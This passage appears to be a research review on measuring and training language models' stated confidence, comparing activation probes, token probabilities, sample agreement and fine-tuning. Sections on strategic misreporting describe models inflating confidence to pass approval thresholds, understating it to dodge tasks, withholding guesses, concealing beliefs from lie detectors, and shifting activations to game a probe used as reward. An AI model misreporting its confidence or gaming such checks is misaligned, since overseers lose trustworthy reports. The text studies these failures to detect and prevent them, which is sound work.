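| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 94.2% |

The margin is the network's raw score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which equals the log-odds of P(True) when P(True) is computed from those two words. In the small model every margin was positive, so the written answer was always "yes", but the margins for valid conclusions were usually higher. Subtracting a constant from every margin raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The main fault was a bad threshold, but comparing the probe only with the written answers would have made it look like concealed knowledge of the logic.

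The 8B model had a different problem, which was that it wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies. These replies lowered its accuracy but gave no evidence about what it had computed internally.

A bad threshold can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Recalling obscure facts may also differ from solving logic problems, where the prompt contains everything needed. Villuri and colleagues themselves found a clearer gap when the model had to follow a few moves on a grid and check the final position. The AUROC was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the margin. On longer paths both were close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little latent knowledge.

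Together, the two studies support a limited version of the first explanation. Activations sometimes contain information about correctness that the output probabilities lack, but comparing a probe with written answers or raw self-reports greatly exaggerates the amount of this extra information.

### What a probe's success shows

Researchers train a probe on labels, so it can learn a rule that the model itself never applies. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, which only the probe itself can learn. The probe's selectivity is

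selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 85% accuracy on the real task and 80% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used spurious features.

When a confidence probe is tested against a control with random labels, those labels have to follow something that recurs in the test set. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, so even a poor probe looks selective. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes on chains of reasoning. The first gives every position in the chain a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position.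 The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. For a confidence probe, one could shuffle the correctness labels within each subject. A probe that had only learned which subjects are hard would do about as well on the shuffled labels.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raise the more basic objection that even a probe that reliably separates true from false sentences may be tracking something other than what the model believes. Training a control probe on random labels can't settle this, because a property can be present in the activations without the model using it.

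Stronger baselines are part of the reply. Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with everything available without access to the activations, including the answer's text, the difficulty of the task and the output margin. When models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data. In the logic task, where the written answer was a single word, such features could not explain the probe's score of 0.964. A text encoder reached only 0.642 and word overlap 0.759.

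Another model's activations make a harder baseline. A probe on Phi-3.5's activations judged the same logical conclusions with an AUROC of 0.990, higher than the probe on Qwen3-0.6B's own activations. A high probe score alone is therefore no evidence that a model has information found nowhere else. The result doesn't mean that Qwen failed to work out the answer, since both models read the same premises.

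Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for such private information directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, either from its own activations or from those of other models reading the same question. On mathematics, other models' activations worked as well as the model's own. On factual questions, other models' activations worked about as well for two of the three models.

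Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide private information. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine comparisons, but none on mathematics.

The factual result is good evidence that a model's activations contain information specific to that model, perhaps about whether it has retrieved the fact. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because the questions were selected so that one model is right when the other is wrong. Any sign of the other model's own success therefore misleads its probe. On an ordinary mix of questions, the gain from model-specific information would be smaller.

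Another test is whether a probe still works on new data. The logic probe worked on argument structures missing from its training set, and it reached 0.897 on false conclusions built from almost exactly the same words as the true ones. But Villuri and colleagues found that rough automatic labels created an apparent signal that also passed their transfer tests. If a grader tends to mark long answers correct in both data sets, a probe for length will seem to detect correctness in both.

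Intervention comes closest to testing whether the model uses the information. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a layer's activations while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. A change shows that the vector's direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, since adding a large vector may produce activations that never otherwise occur. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is also inconclusive, because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

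### Separate directions for accuracy and self-report

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for accuracy and stated confidence in the same activations. To measure accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were correct. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's output correlated with this share at 0.80. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only how likely it was to answer correctly.

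Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the accuracy and self-report probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to put it into words.

Two probes whose weight vectors are at right angles can still have strongly correlated scores, because activations are correlated. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The cosine similarity between the probes' weights is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand activations would also have a cosine similarity close to 0.

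The angle between the two directions also depends on the method. Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between the average activations of high and low cases. With this method, the cosine between the directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The conditional correlation between the two scores would be more useful than the cosine for deciding whether to combine them.

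Steering gives firmer evidence about self-report. Adding the confidence direction changed the average stated confidence on mathematics questions as follows.

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

The model did not solve the problems in these runs, so its stated confidence changed without any change in the evidence about them. Stated confidence therefore depends on something that can vary independently of accuracy, as the first and third explanations both predict.

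Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each self-report, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This is a practical way to make a model state the probe's estimate. But the researchers supplied the link between the two directions, so the improvement doesn't show that the model was already using its accuracy signal. To test whether it was, researchers could steer the accuracy direction itself and check whether the model then abstains or revises its answer more often.

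The accuracy probe also used activations from before the model answered, so it scored the question and not any particular answer.

### Self-report as commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested the third explanation. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence. Later it was given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

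The main measure was the AUROC for predicting the later decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness. For self-report, this difference was between 0.05 and 0.26 in eight combinations of four non-reasoning models and two question sets. For recalibrated token probability, it was usually close to zero. In reasoning models, self-report predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16.

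The difference alone proves little, because if the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, confidence predicts the decision perfectly, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each signal that the other could predict and tested the remainder. The table gives median AUROCs for the non-reasoning models.

| What was left of | Predicting correctness | Predicting the later decision |
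|---|---|---|
| Self-report, without token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without self-report | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining self-report still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but no longer predicted whether the answer was right. This is hard to explain if self-report is only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B followed the same pattern. Immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, a probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as the model's three output signals combined. The position that best predicts the model's behaviour therefore held little information beyond those signals about whether its answers were right. Steering along the part of the self-report direction that did not overlap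 with token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

The result could also mean that the model is reporting a sincere but poor estimate of correctness. Suppose the network bases this estimate on the evidence for its answer and the familiarity of the topic, but familiarity does not predict correctness. The self-report and the later decision both depend on the estimate. Removing the evidence would leave familiarity, which predicts the decision but not correctness, so the data would look the same. Kumaran allows for something like this, describing self-report as a confidence signal tied more closely to behaviour than to truth.

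One could separate the two interpretations by telling the model how serious an error would be before asking for its confidence. An estimate of correctness should stay the same when errors become more serious, while readiness to commit should fall.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study led by Kumaran, found that activations just before the answer in Gemma 3 27B explained 39% of the variance in self-report and 58% in recalibrated token probability. Adding either signal to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. Both signals therefore seem to reflect parts of the same richer internal state.

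In the Gemma study, the model's activations from before it chose an option did not contain much hidden knowledge of correctness. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability. This seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, but the tasks differ. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues ranked many possible answers to one question, using activations recorded with each answer in place. The Gemma study compared different questions.

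The same study steered Gemma towards low or high confidence, and the model's abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the low end to 7.0% at the high end. This effect may partly follow from the method, so it may be weaker evidence that confidence controls the decision than it appears. The researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, which is very close to the decision itself.

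The commitment result suggests giving self-report little weight in a combined estimate when token probabilities are available from a non-reasoning model. Across Kumaran's combinations, self-report accounted for a median of 2% of the explained variation in correctness that no other signal covered. The advice doesn't extend to every model, since self-report ranked answers better than token probability in four of seven combinations with reasoning models. The strong self-reports in the Meyer study must also track correctness closely, though they may track other things too.

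### One belief or several

The first three explanations assume that the model contains a definite estimate, which its self-report may or may not match. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using only what models write. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average outcome. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, giving a probability in some form for three of them and making a decision, such as whether to accept a bet, for the others.

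Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive. They estimate z from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the rest. If the responses have nothing in common, no value of z can predict them well.

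For the most capable models, z ranked the held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Small models were much less predictable.

One stated probability often captured most of z. Smolin and Wilder measured this by comparing how far above chance the predictions were with that number alone and with all the other responses. Chance is 50%, so if all the responses rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 86%, it recovers 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the predictive performance. The best models exceeded 90%, while weak models were far below that.

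A model can also have one belief and apply it inconsistently. Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one otherwise, so accepting it gains points on average when the event's probability is above one third. With β = 2, a model that switches from refusing to accepting at one third has α = 1.4. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction about probabilities. Their responses to the bets and the instructions still rose and fell together, so refusing a bet that the model's stated probability favors is not enough to show that it has no belief.

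These results count against the fourth explanation for strong models, at least in these settings. They fit Kumaran's findings better than they first appear to, because in both studies what a model reports is closely related to what it decides. Smolin and Wilder show that the report and the decision share a common state, while Kumaran questions how well that state tracks the truth, since a coherent belief can be wrong. Smolin and Wilder's method uses no activations, so it can't detect knowledge that never affects a response.

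For weaker models, the fourth explanation remains plausible. In *Not One Belief*, P(True) and a probe gave similar rankings until a user challenged Qwen2.5-7B. The rankings then diverged, and no single number could have predicted both scores after the challenge.

Even a coherent model may not have a single belief about each question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A self-report from one run can therefore differ from the agreement among ten others because the model reached different conclusions in different runs. Averaging self-reports over the same runs used to measure agreement would make the comparison fairer.

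### Misreporting that training has rewarded

A model can fail to express doubt even if its training never rewarded it for hiding doubt. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training on how to answer people. The model assigned much lower token probabilities to invented historical events than to real ones. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its answers about unfamiliar things and 8.3% of its answers about familiar ones. In classical texts, such phrases are often a polite opening to a confident answer. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, but the model clearly had a signal of unfamiliarity that it did not express as doubt.

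Rewards can produce misreporting when they depend on the report itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes the general point that truthful reporting stops being the best policy once a report affects the reward in some way other than through its accuracy. A short calculation shows two forms this can take. Let p be the model's own probability that its answer is correct and r the confidence it reports. Under a reward based on the Brier score,

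expected reward = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest at r = p. Now add a bonus of λr for sounding confident. The best report becomes

r = p + λ/2.

With λ = 0.2, every report below 1 is 0.1 too high. Recalibration removes this error because those reports are still in the correct order.

A bonus for passing a threshold does more damage. Suppose the system approves any answer with a reported confidence of at least t, and approval adds a bonus b to the score. Raising the report from p to t lowers the expected score by (t − p)² before the bonus, so it gives a net gain whenever p is between t − √b and t. With t = 0.9 and b = 0.04, every answer with p between 0.7 and 0.9 gets a report of 0.9. Recalibration can replace 0.9 with the average accuracy of these answers, but it can't recover the differences between them.

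Rewards can also encourage a model to report too little confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides after each confidence report whether to give the agent the task. An agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, so that the user does the task instead and never sees the agent fail.

The reward can distort the model's answer instead of its stated confidence. Under the Brier reward above, a guess with a 40% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.24 when the model reports its confidence honestly, while a deliberate non-answer with zero confidence receives no penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a related case, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model withheld educated guesses at the end of training with a Brier-type reward. The examples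 are three hand-picked responses, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Why averaging fails if the report is strategic

Averaging makes sense when each channel contributes evidence and its errors don't depend on how people will use the result. A strategic report violates this assumption. In the threshold example, suppose an answer has p = 0.72, which a good probe estimates correctly, while the model reports 0.9. Averaging gives 0.81, but the report shows only that p is between 0.7 and 0.9. The probe's estimate is already in that range, so the report adds no information and the best estimate is still 0.72.

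Averaging can also encourage more exaggeration if training rewards the model for reaching a threshold on the combined score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the probe and self-report have equal weight. If the probe gives 0.65, a self-report of 0.95 is enough to reach the threshold. Any decrease in the probe's score can be offset by an equal increase in the self-report, up to the limit of 1.

A model's stated confidence can also be too low. If the probe gives 0.9 but the model reports 0.3 to avoid the task, the average of 0.6 looks like ordinary uncertainty and hides the disagreement.

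Answers marked right or wrong help only if they come from a setting with the same rewards. A regression can then learn how much weight to give a self-reported confidence of 0.9. If the rewards change, the old weights no longer apply. Leaving the self-report out of the estimate is then safer, with a large gap between it and the other signals treated as a reason for a person to check the answer. The probe and sample agreement also need testing under the new rewards, because training can change the activations and the answers.

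### Evidence of strategic misreporting

All the other explanations can also produce a high self-report beside a low probe score, so this pattern is not evidence of strategic reporting. A more direct test is to change the consequences of the report while keeping the question and the answer fixed. For example, one prompt could tell the model that a high number will get its answer approved, another that one will get it extra work, and a third that nobody will act on the number. A strategic report should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

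A model might also change its number because the prompt suggests what the user wants to hear, or because the consequences make it more or less willing to commit. To help separate these possibilities, the researcher could ask the same model, in a separate run, to bet privately on its answer under rules that reward only accuracy. If its bets imply a probability of 0.7 under every prompt, while the number shown to the approver moves between 0.5 and 0.95, misreporting is the best explanation. If the bets move with the reports, the prompts have changed the model's estimate or its general caution.

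*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The equivalent for confidence is a report that moves away from the model's measured accuracy when misreporting is rewarded and returns to it when the reward stops.

Probes are weaker evidence here than their reputation as lie detectors suggests. Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a lie detector. When they removed a news article or added a false one, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the model's forecast in 84% of cases. That forecast was the model's own stated probability, so the probe and the self-report agreed in those cases. The model's written reasoning, however, sometimes left out the article's influence.

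*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal a belief, after verifying the belief in each model's written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities worked on models that were only prompted to lie, and tended to work better on more capable ones, but they all did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning. A probe's failure to find deception is therefore weak evidence that a self-report is honest, particularly if training has rewarded the model for concealing what it believes.

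## Training the self-report to match another channel

Pooling requires a reading from every channel for every answer. A developer can instead collect another channel's readings in advance and fine-tune the model (train it further) on them, to make its self-report roughly match the number that channel would have given.

### The procedure and what it saves

The developer samples answers to a large set of questions and computes a target confidence for each answer, either a calibrated probe score or the sample agreement. A program replaces the model's own number with the target, so "York, 85" becomes "York, 66". After fine-tuning on the edited answers, the model states numbers like these targets itself, and the developer drops the probe or the extra samples. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* tested an early version on a small model. It used held-out data to convert uncertainty estimates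 into probabilities before writing them into the training answers.

Training the self-report to match sample agreement saves computation when the model is used. Training it to match a probe, which already takes little computation to run, gives people who see only the model's text a number based on its activations. Preparing the training data can take a lot of computation. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 300,000 answers to build one training set, enough for ten answers to each of 30,000 questions.

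*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* avoids having to generate the answer at all. It trains a probe on activations recorded after the answer, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's scores from activations recorded before the answer. Neither the language model nor its self-report changes. On factual questions, the average AUROC over five open models was 0.696 for an ordinary probe before the answer, 0.731 for the distilled predictor and 0.756 for the probe after the answer. The distilled predictor thus closed 58% of the gap between the two probes, compared with 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. The published figures are 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because they are averages of each model's percentage. Waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times the resources. However, the distilled predictor did much worse when moved to another subject area, and it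 cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Teaching a model its probe score

Xi and colleagues used two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using activations from the token just before the final answer, and sampled 20 new answers to each of 15,000 questions. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe score in the final line and wherever the reasoning mentioned a confidence number. A separate model then rejected answers whose wording no longer matched the new score, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. They fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

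The table gives Qwen3-14B's results on new trivia questions and its average results on three other sets of factual questions. One version of the model learned from sample agreement, and another from the share of each question's samples that were correct.

| Score | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-report | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
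| Original, after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on sample agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Trained on share correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Trained on probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

Isotonic regression worked on trivia but transferred poorly to the other sets, while training on the probe score helped on all of them. Fine-tuning without replacing the confidence numbers left the ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new targets. The probe still did better than the model trained on its scores, although the comparison is not exact because the probe scored the original model's answers. Anyone who can read the activations has little reason to stop using the probe.

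The trained self-report also performs poorly when accuracy is very low. On SimpleQA, where the model was right 7.6% of the time, the self-report's Brier score was 0.105. Always stating a confidence of 0.076 would have given a better score of 0.070.

The share correct was a more accurate target than the probe score, yet it produced a worse self-report. With ten samples per question, the share correct had a typical error of 0.077 as an estimate of the model's true accuracy, while the average probe score had one of 0.187. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a target only as far as its activations predict it. The probe score is computed from activations, whereas the share correct also contains variation that the model can only memorise, one training question at a time. In support of this explanation, on training questions the model almost never got right, the model trained on the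 share correct missed its own targets by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the model trained on the probe's ranking.

The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Among Qwen's answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650. Using each question's average probe score as the target for all its answers lowered the ECE on the other sets from 0.113 to 0.099. The trained self-report is therefore best read as an estimate of whether the model can answer the question. When the trained model gave several incompatible answers to one trivia question, their stated confidences added up to 1.38 on average, compared with 2.29 for the original model. The total should not exceed 1, because at most one of the answers can be right.

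### A training set with almost no low targets

The choice of training examples can make the method fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a test on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. After training, the AUROC of the self-report fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required the project to stop at that point.

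Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. Accuracy stayed at 49.7%. Cacioli ran this experiment after the earlier one failed, and used one model and one training run.

The new self-report was almost always either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. These figures imply a Brier score of about 0.21. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would reduce it to about 0.175.

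Cacioli used the answer key to count correct samples, so the targets were not sample agreement, despite the title. The difference matters most for self-consistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the target is 5%, but sample agreement would have taught it to state the highest confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did use agreement as the target in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, grouping the answers by meaning.

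Whether that is a fault depends on the aim. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) aims to make the decisiveness of a model's wording closely match a measure of the model's own confidence in the claim. If that measure is agreement among samples, a firmly worded error that recurs in every sample counts as perfectly faithful. But a user deciding whether to accept an answer needs the stated confidence to match how often such answers are correct.

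### Scoring the self-report against the outcome

Training can also skip the second channel and reward the self-report for matching the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. An answer with mark y and stated confidence q earns

reward = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always earns more on average. A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average, while a non-answer with zero confidence earns nothing. Under the Brier term alone, the non-answer would score higher than the guess.

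The logarithmic score would bring that problem back. The expected reward at q = p would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive a reward of zero, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove their result only for bounded scores. *Rewarding Doubt* bases its reward on the logarithmic score and reports much better calibration, including on unfamiliar tasks.

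Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with some of the supporting paragraphs removed, and also tested it on six other question sets. The first three rows come from a model rewarded only for correct answers.

| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
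| Separate classifier (a second fine-tuned model) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Self-report after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same with the RLCR reward (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). The probe probably could have been stronger, because it used the last layer, and Xi and colleagues found that probes in the middle of the network transferred better than those near the output.

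The closest comparison between the two kinds of training uses *ConfTuner* (2025), which fine-tunes the model directly on the Brier score of the confidence tokens it might write. In a single run on Qwen3-14B by Xi and colleagues, ConfTuner had an AUROC of 0.815 and a Brier score of 0.136 on the three other sets. Both were better than the results of training on the probe score, though its ECE of 0.125 was slightly worse. The probe may therefore be unnecessary, since training it already requires marked answers, which can be used to train the self-report directly.

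ConfTuner had a different weakness, which was that the confidence in its reasoning and its final number could disagree. About 22% of the answers mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points. After training on probe scores, the gap was that large in 0.1% of such answers. Xi and colleagues also tried a reward like RLCR's on Qwen3-14B, but the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps. They had done little tuning, so the failure is better evidence that the method can be sensitive to its settings than of how well it can work.

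### A new scale or a new report

Training raised the AUROC in most of these studies, so it did more than change the scale. A change of scale alone would leave the AUROC the same, as isotonic regression does. Xi and colleagues also separated the effects of ranking and scale by using hybrid targets. Targets with the ranking of the share correct and the probe's range of values left the ECE on the other sets at 0.233. Targets with the probe's ranking and the range of the share correct lowered it to 0.145, most of the way to 0.113. The ranking therefore mattered more than the scale on new kinds of question.

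The change was largest where the original self-reports were most wrong. On the 10% of trivia questions with the lowest original self-reports, those reports averaged 0.68, but only 14% of the answers were correct. On the same questions, the probe's estimates averaged 0.19, and the self-reports of the model trained on the probe averaged 0.30.

Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) also trained self-reports on probe scores, in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the trained self-reports recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Copying activations at the position where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Cacioli concludes that the training repaired the connection between an internal signal of correctness and the stated number.

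The same results would appear if the model had only learned to compute the probe's formula. One could test for this by repeating Kumaran's test of commitment, or the bets of Smolin and Wilder, after training. If the model's decisions to answer, abstain or bet follow the new number, the training has changed something the model uses, but if they still follow the old self-report, it has changed only what the model writes. The distinction hardly matters for combining channels, because a number copied from the probe adds nothing to the probe in either case. Steering the activations is another way to change the report. Ji, Yu and colleagues found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction governs how uncertain a model's wording sounds.

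### What pooling loses

Training a self-report to match a probe can make the self-report much better on its own but make the combined estimate worse. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.80, the self-report has an AUROC of 0.70, and their conditional correlation is 0.3. The formula for normally distributed scores gives a combined AUROC of 0.813. If training raises the self-report's AUROC to 0.78 and the correlation to 0.9, the combined AUROC is only 0.80, the same as the probe alone.

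Agreement between the two signals also becomes weaker evidence. With a base rate of 0.6, two calibrated scores of 0.9 from separate evidence justify a confidence of 0.98. If one score is a copy of the other, they justify only 0.9. A pool fitted before the training would still give 0.98.

No published study appears to have measured the conditional correlation between channels before and after such training. The closest figures come from Xi and colleagues, who correlated the probe's scores with the self-reports of three versions of Qwen3-14B, each averaged by question. The version trained on the model's own original self-reports stands in for the model before this training.

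| Questions | Trained on original self-report | Trained on sample agreement | Trained on probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| NQ-open | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

These correlations mix right and wrong answers, so they would rise somewhat just because the self-report got better at telling the two apart. Correcting for this with a formula that assumes normally distributed scores suggests that the correlation on TriviaQA, conditional on whether the answer is right, rose from about 0.7 to 0.84. This estimate is rough because the scores are far from normal and the probe used the original model's activations, not those of the trained versions.

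Training on sample agreement also moved the self-report towards the probe, although the probe was not used to set the training targets. On the 20% of trivia questions where the probe and sample agreement differed most, the self-report differed by 0.415 on average from sample agreement, which it was trained to match, but by only 0.126 from the probe. This is probably again because the model has to produce its number from its activations, which are also the probe's input.

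For the same reason, a model does not inherit every error in its target. On 134 trivia questions where agreement was far below the probe score, agreement underestimated accuracy by 0.38. The model trained on it overestimated its own accuracy by 0.04, so it mostly did not inherit the error, although Xi and colleagues write that it did. A model is more likely to inherit an error when its activations for a wrong answer resemble those for an answer it knows. In a multiple-choice test, when the model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe averaged 0.67 and every other confidence score was also between 0.65 and 0.89. Marking such answers wrong, as RLCR does, gives the correct target, but it can help on new questions only if something in the activations distinguishes such answers from correct ones.

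### A probe score as a training target

Xi and colleagues computed all the probe scores from the original model's activations before training began, so changes to the model's activations during training could not raise its targets.

Rewarding the model for a high probe score during training would be riskier. A linear probe's log-odds are a weighted sum of activations, so a shift that adds 2.2 to the sum raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 whether or not the answer improves. Training would favour whichever was easier, improving answers or shifting activations. If it was easier to shift activations, the probe's scores would rise but no longer be a useful measure of correctness.

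Selecting among models can have a weaker version of the same effect. A developer who trains many versions and keeps the one whose self-report best matches the probe is favoring agreement even where the probe is wrong. The choice should be based on answers marked for correctness. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, so an old probe needs to be tested, and probably retrained, on the new model's answers.

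### Keeping one channel out of training

A developer who trains the self-report should hold out at least one other channel as a check, and not use it for targets, rewards or choosing between versions. If the targets come from the probe, sample agreement is the natural channel to hold out, because generating fresh samples involves computation that the probe doesn't read. If the targets come from sample agreement, a probe trained on correctness can be the check, but the correlations above suggest it will be less independent than it looks.

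This assumes that the channel left out has information of its own about correctness, and that training does not indirectly change that channel. The second assumption is doubtful because all three channels depend on the same weights. Reinforcement learning in particular may make the samples agree more often, including on wrong answers.

The developer can test both assumptions with marked answers from before and after training, by computing the conditional correlation for each pair of channels within each task and then refitting the pool. Training should raise the correlation between the self-report and its target. A higher correlation between the self-report and the channel left out would mean that the check has lost some of its independence. A change in the correlation between the two untrained channels would show that training affected more than the self-report.
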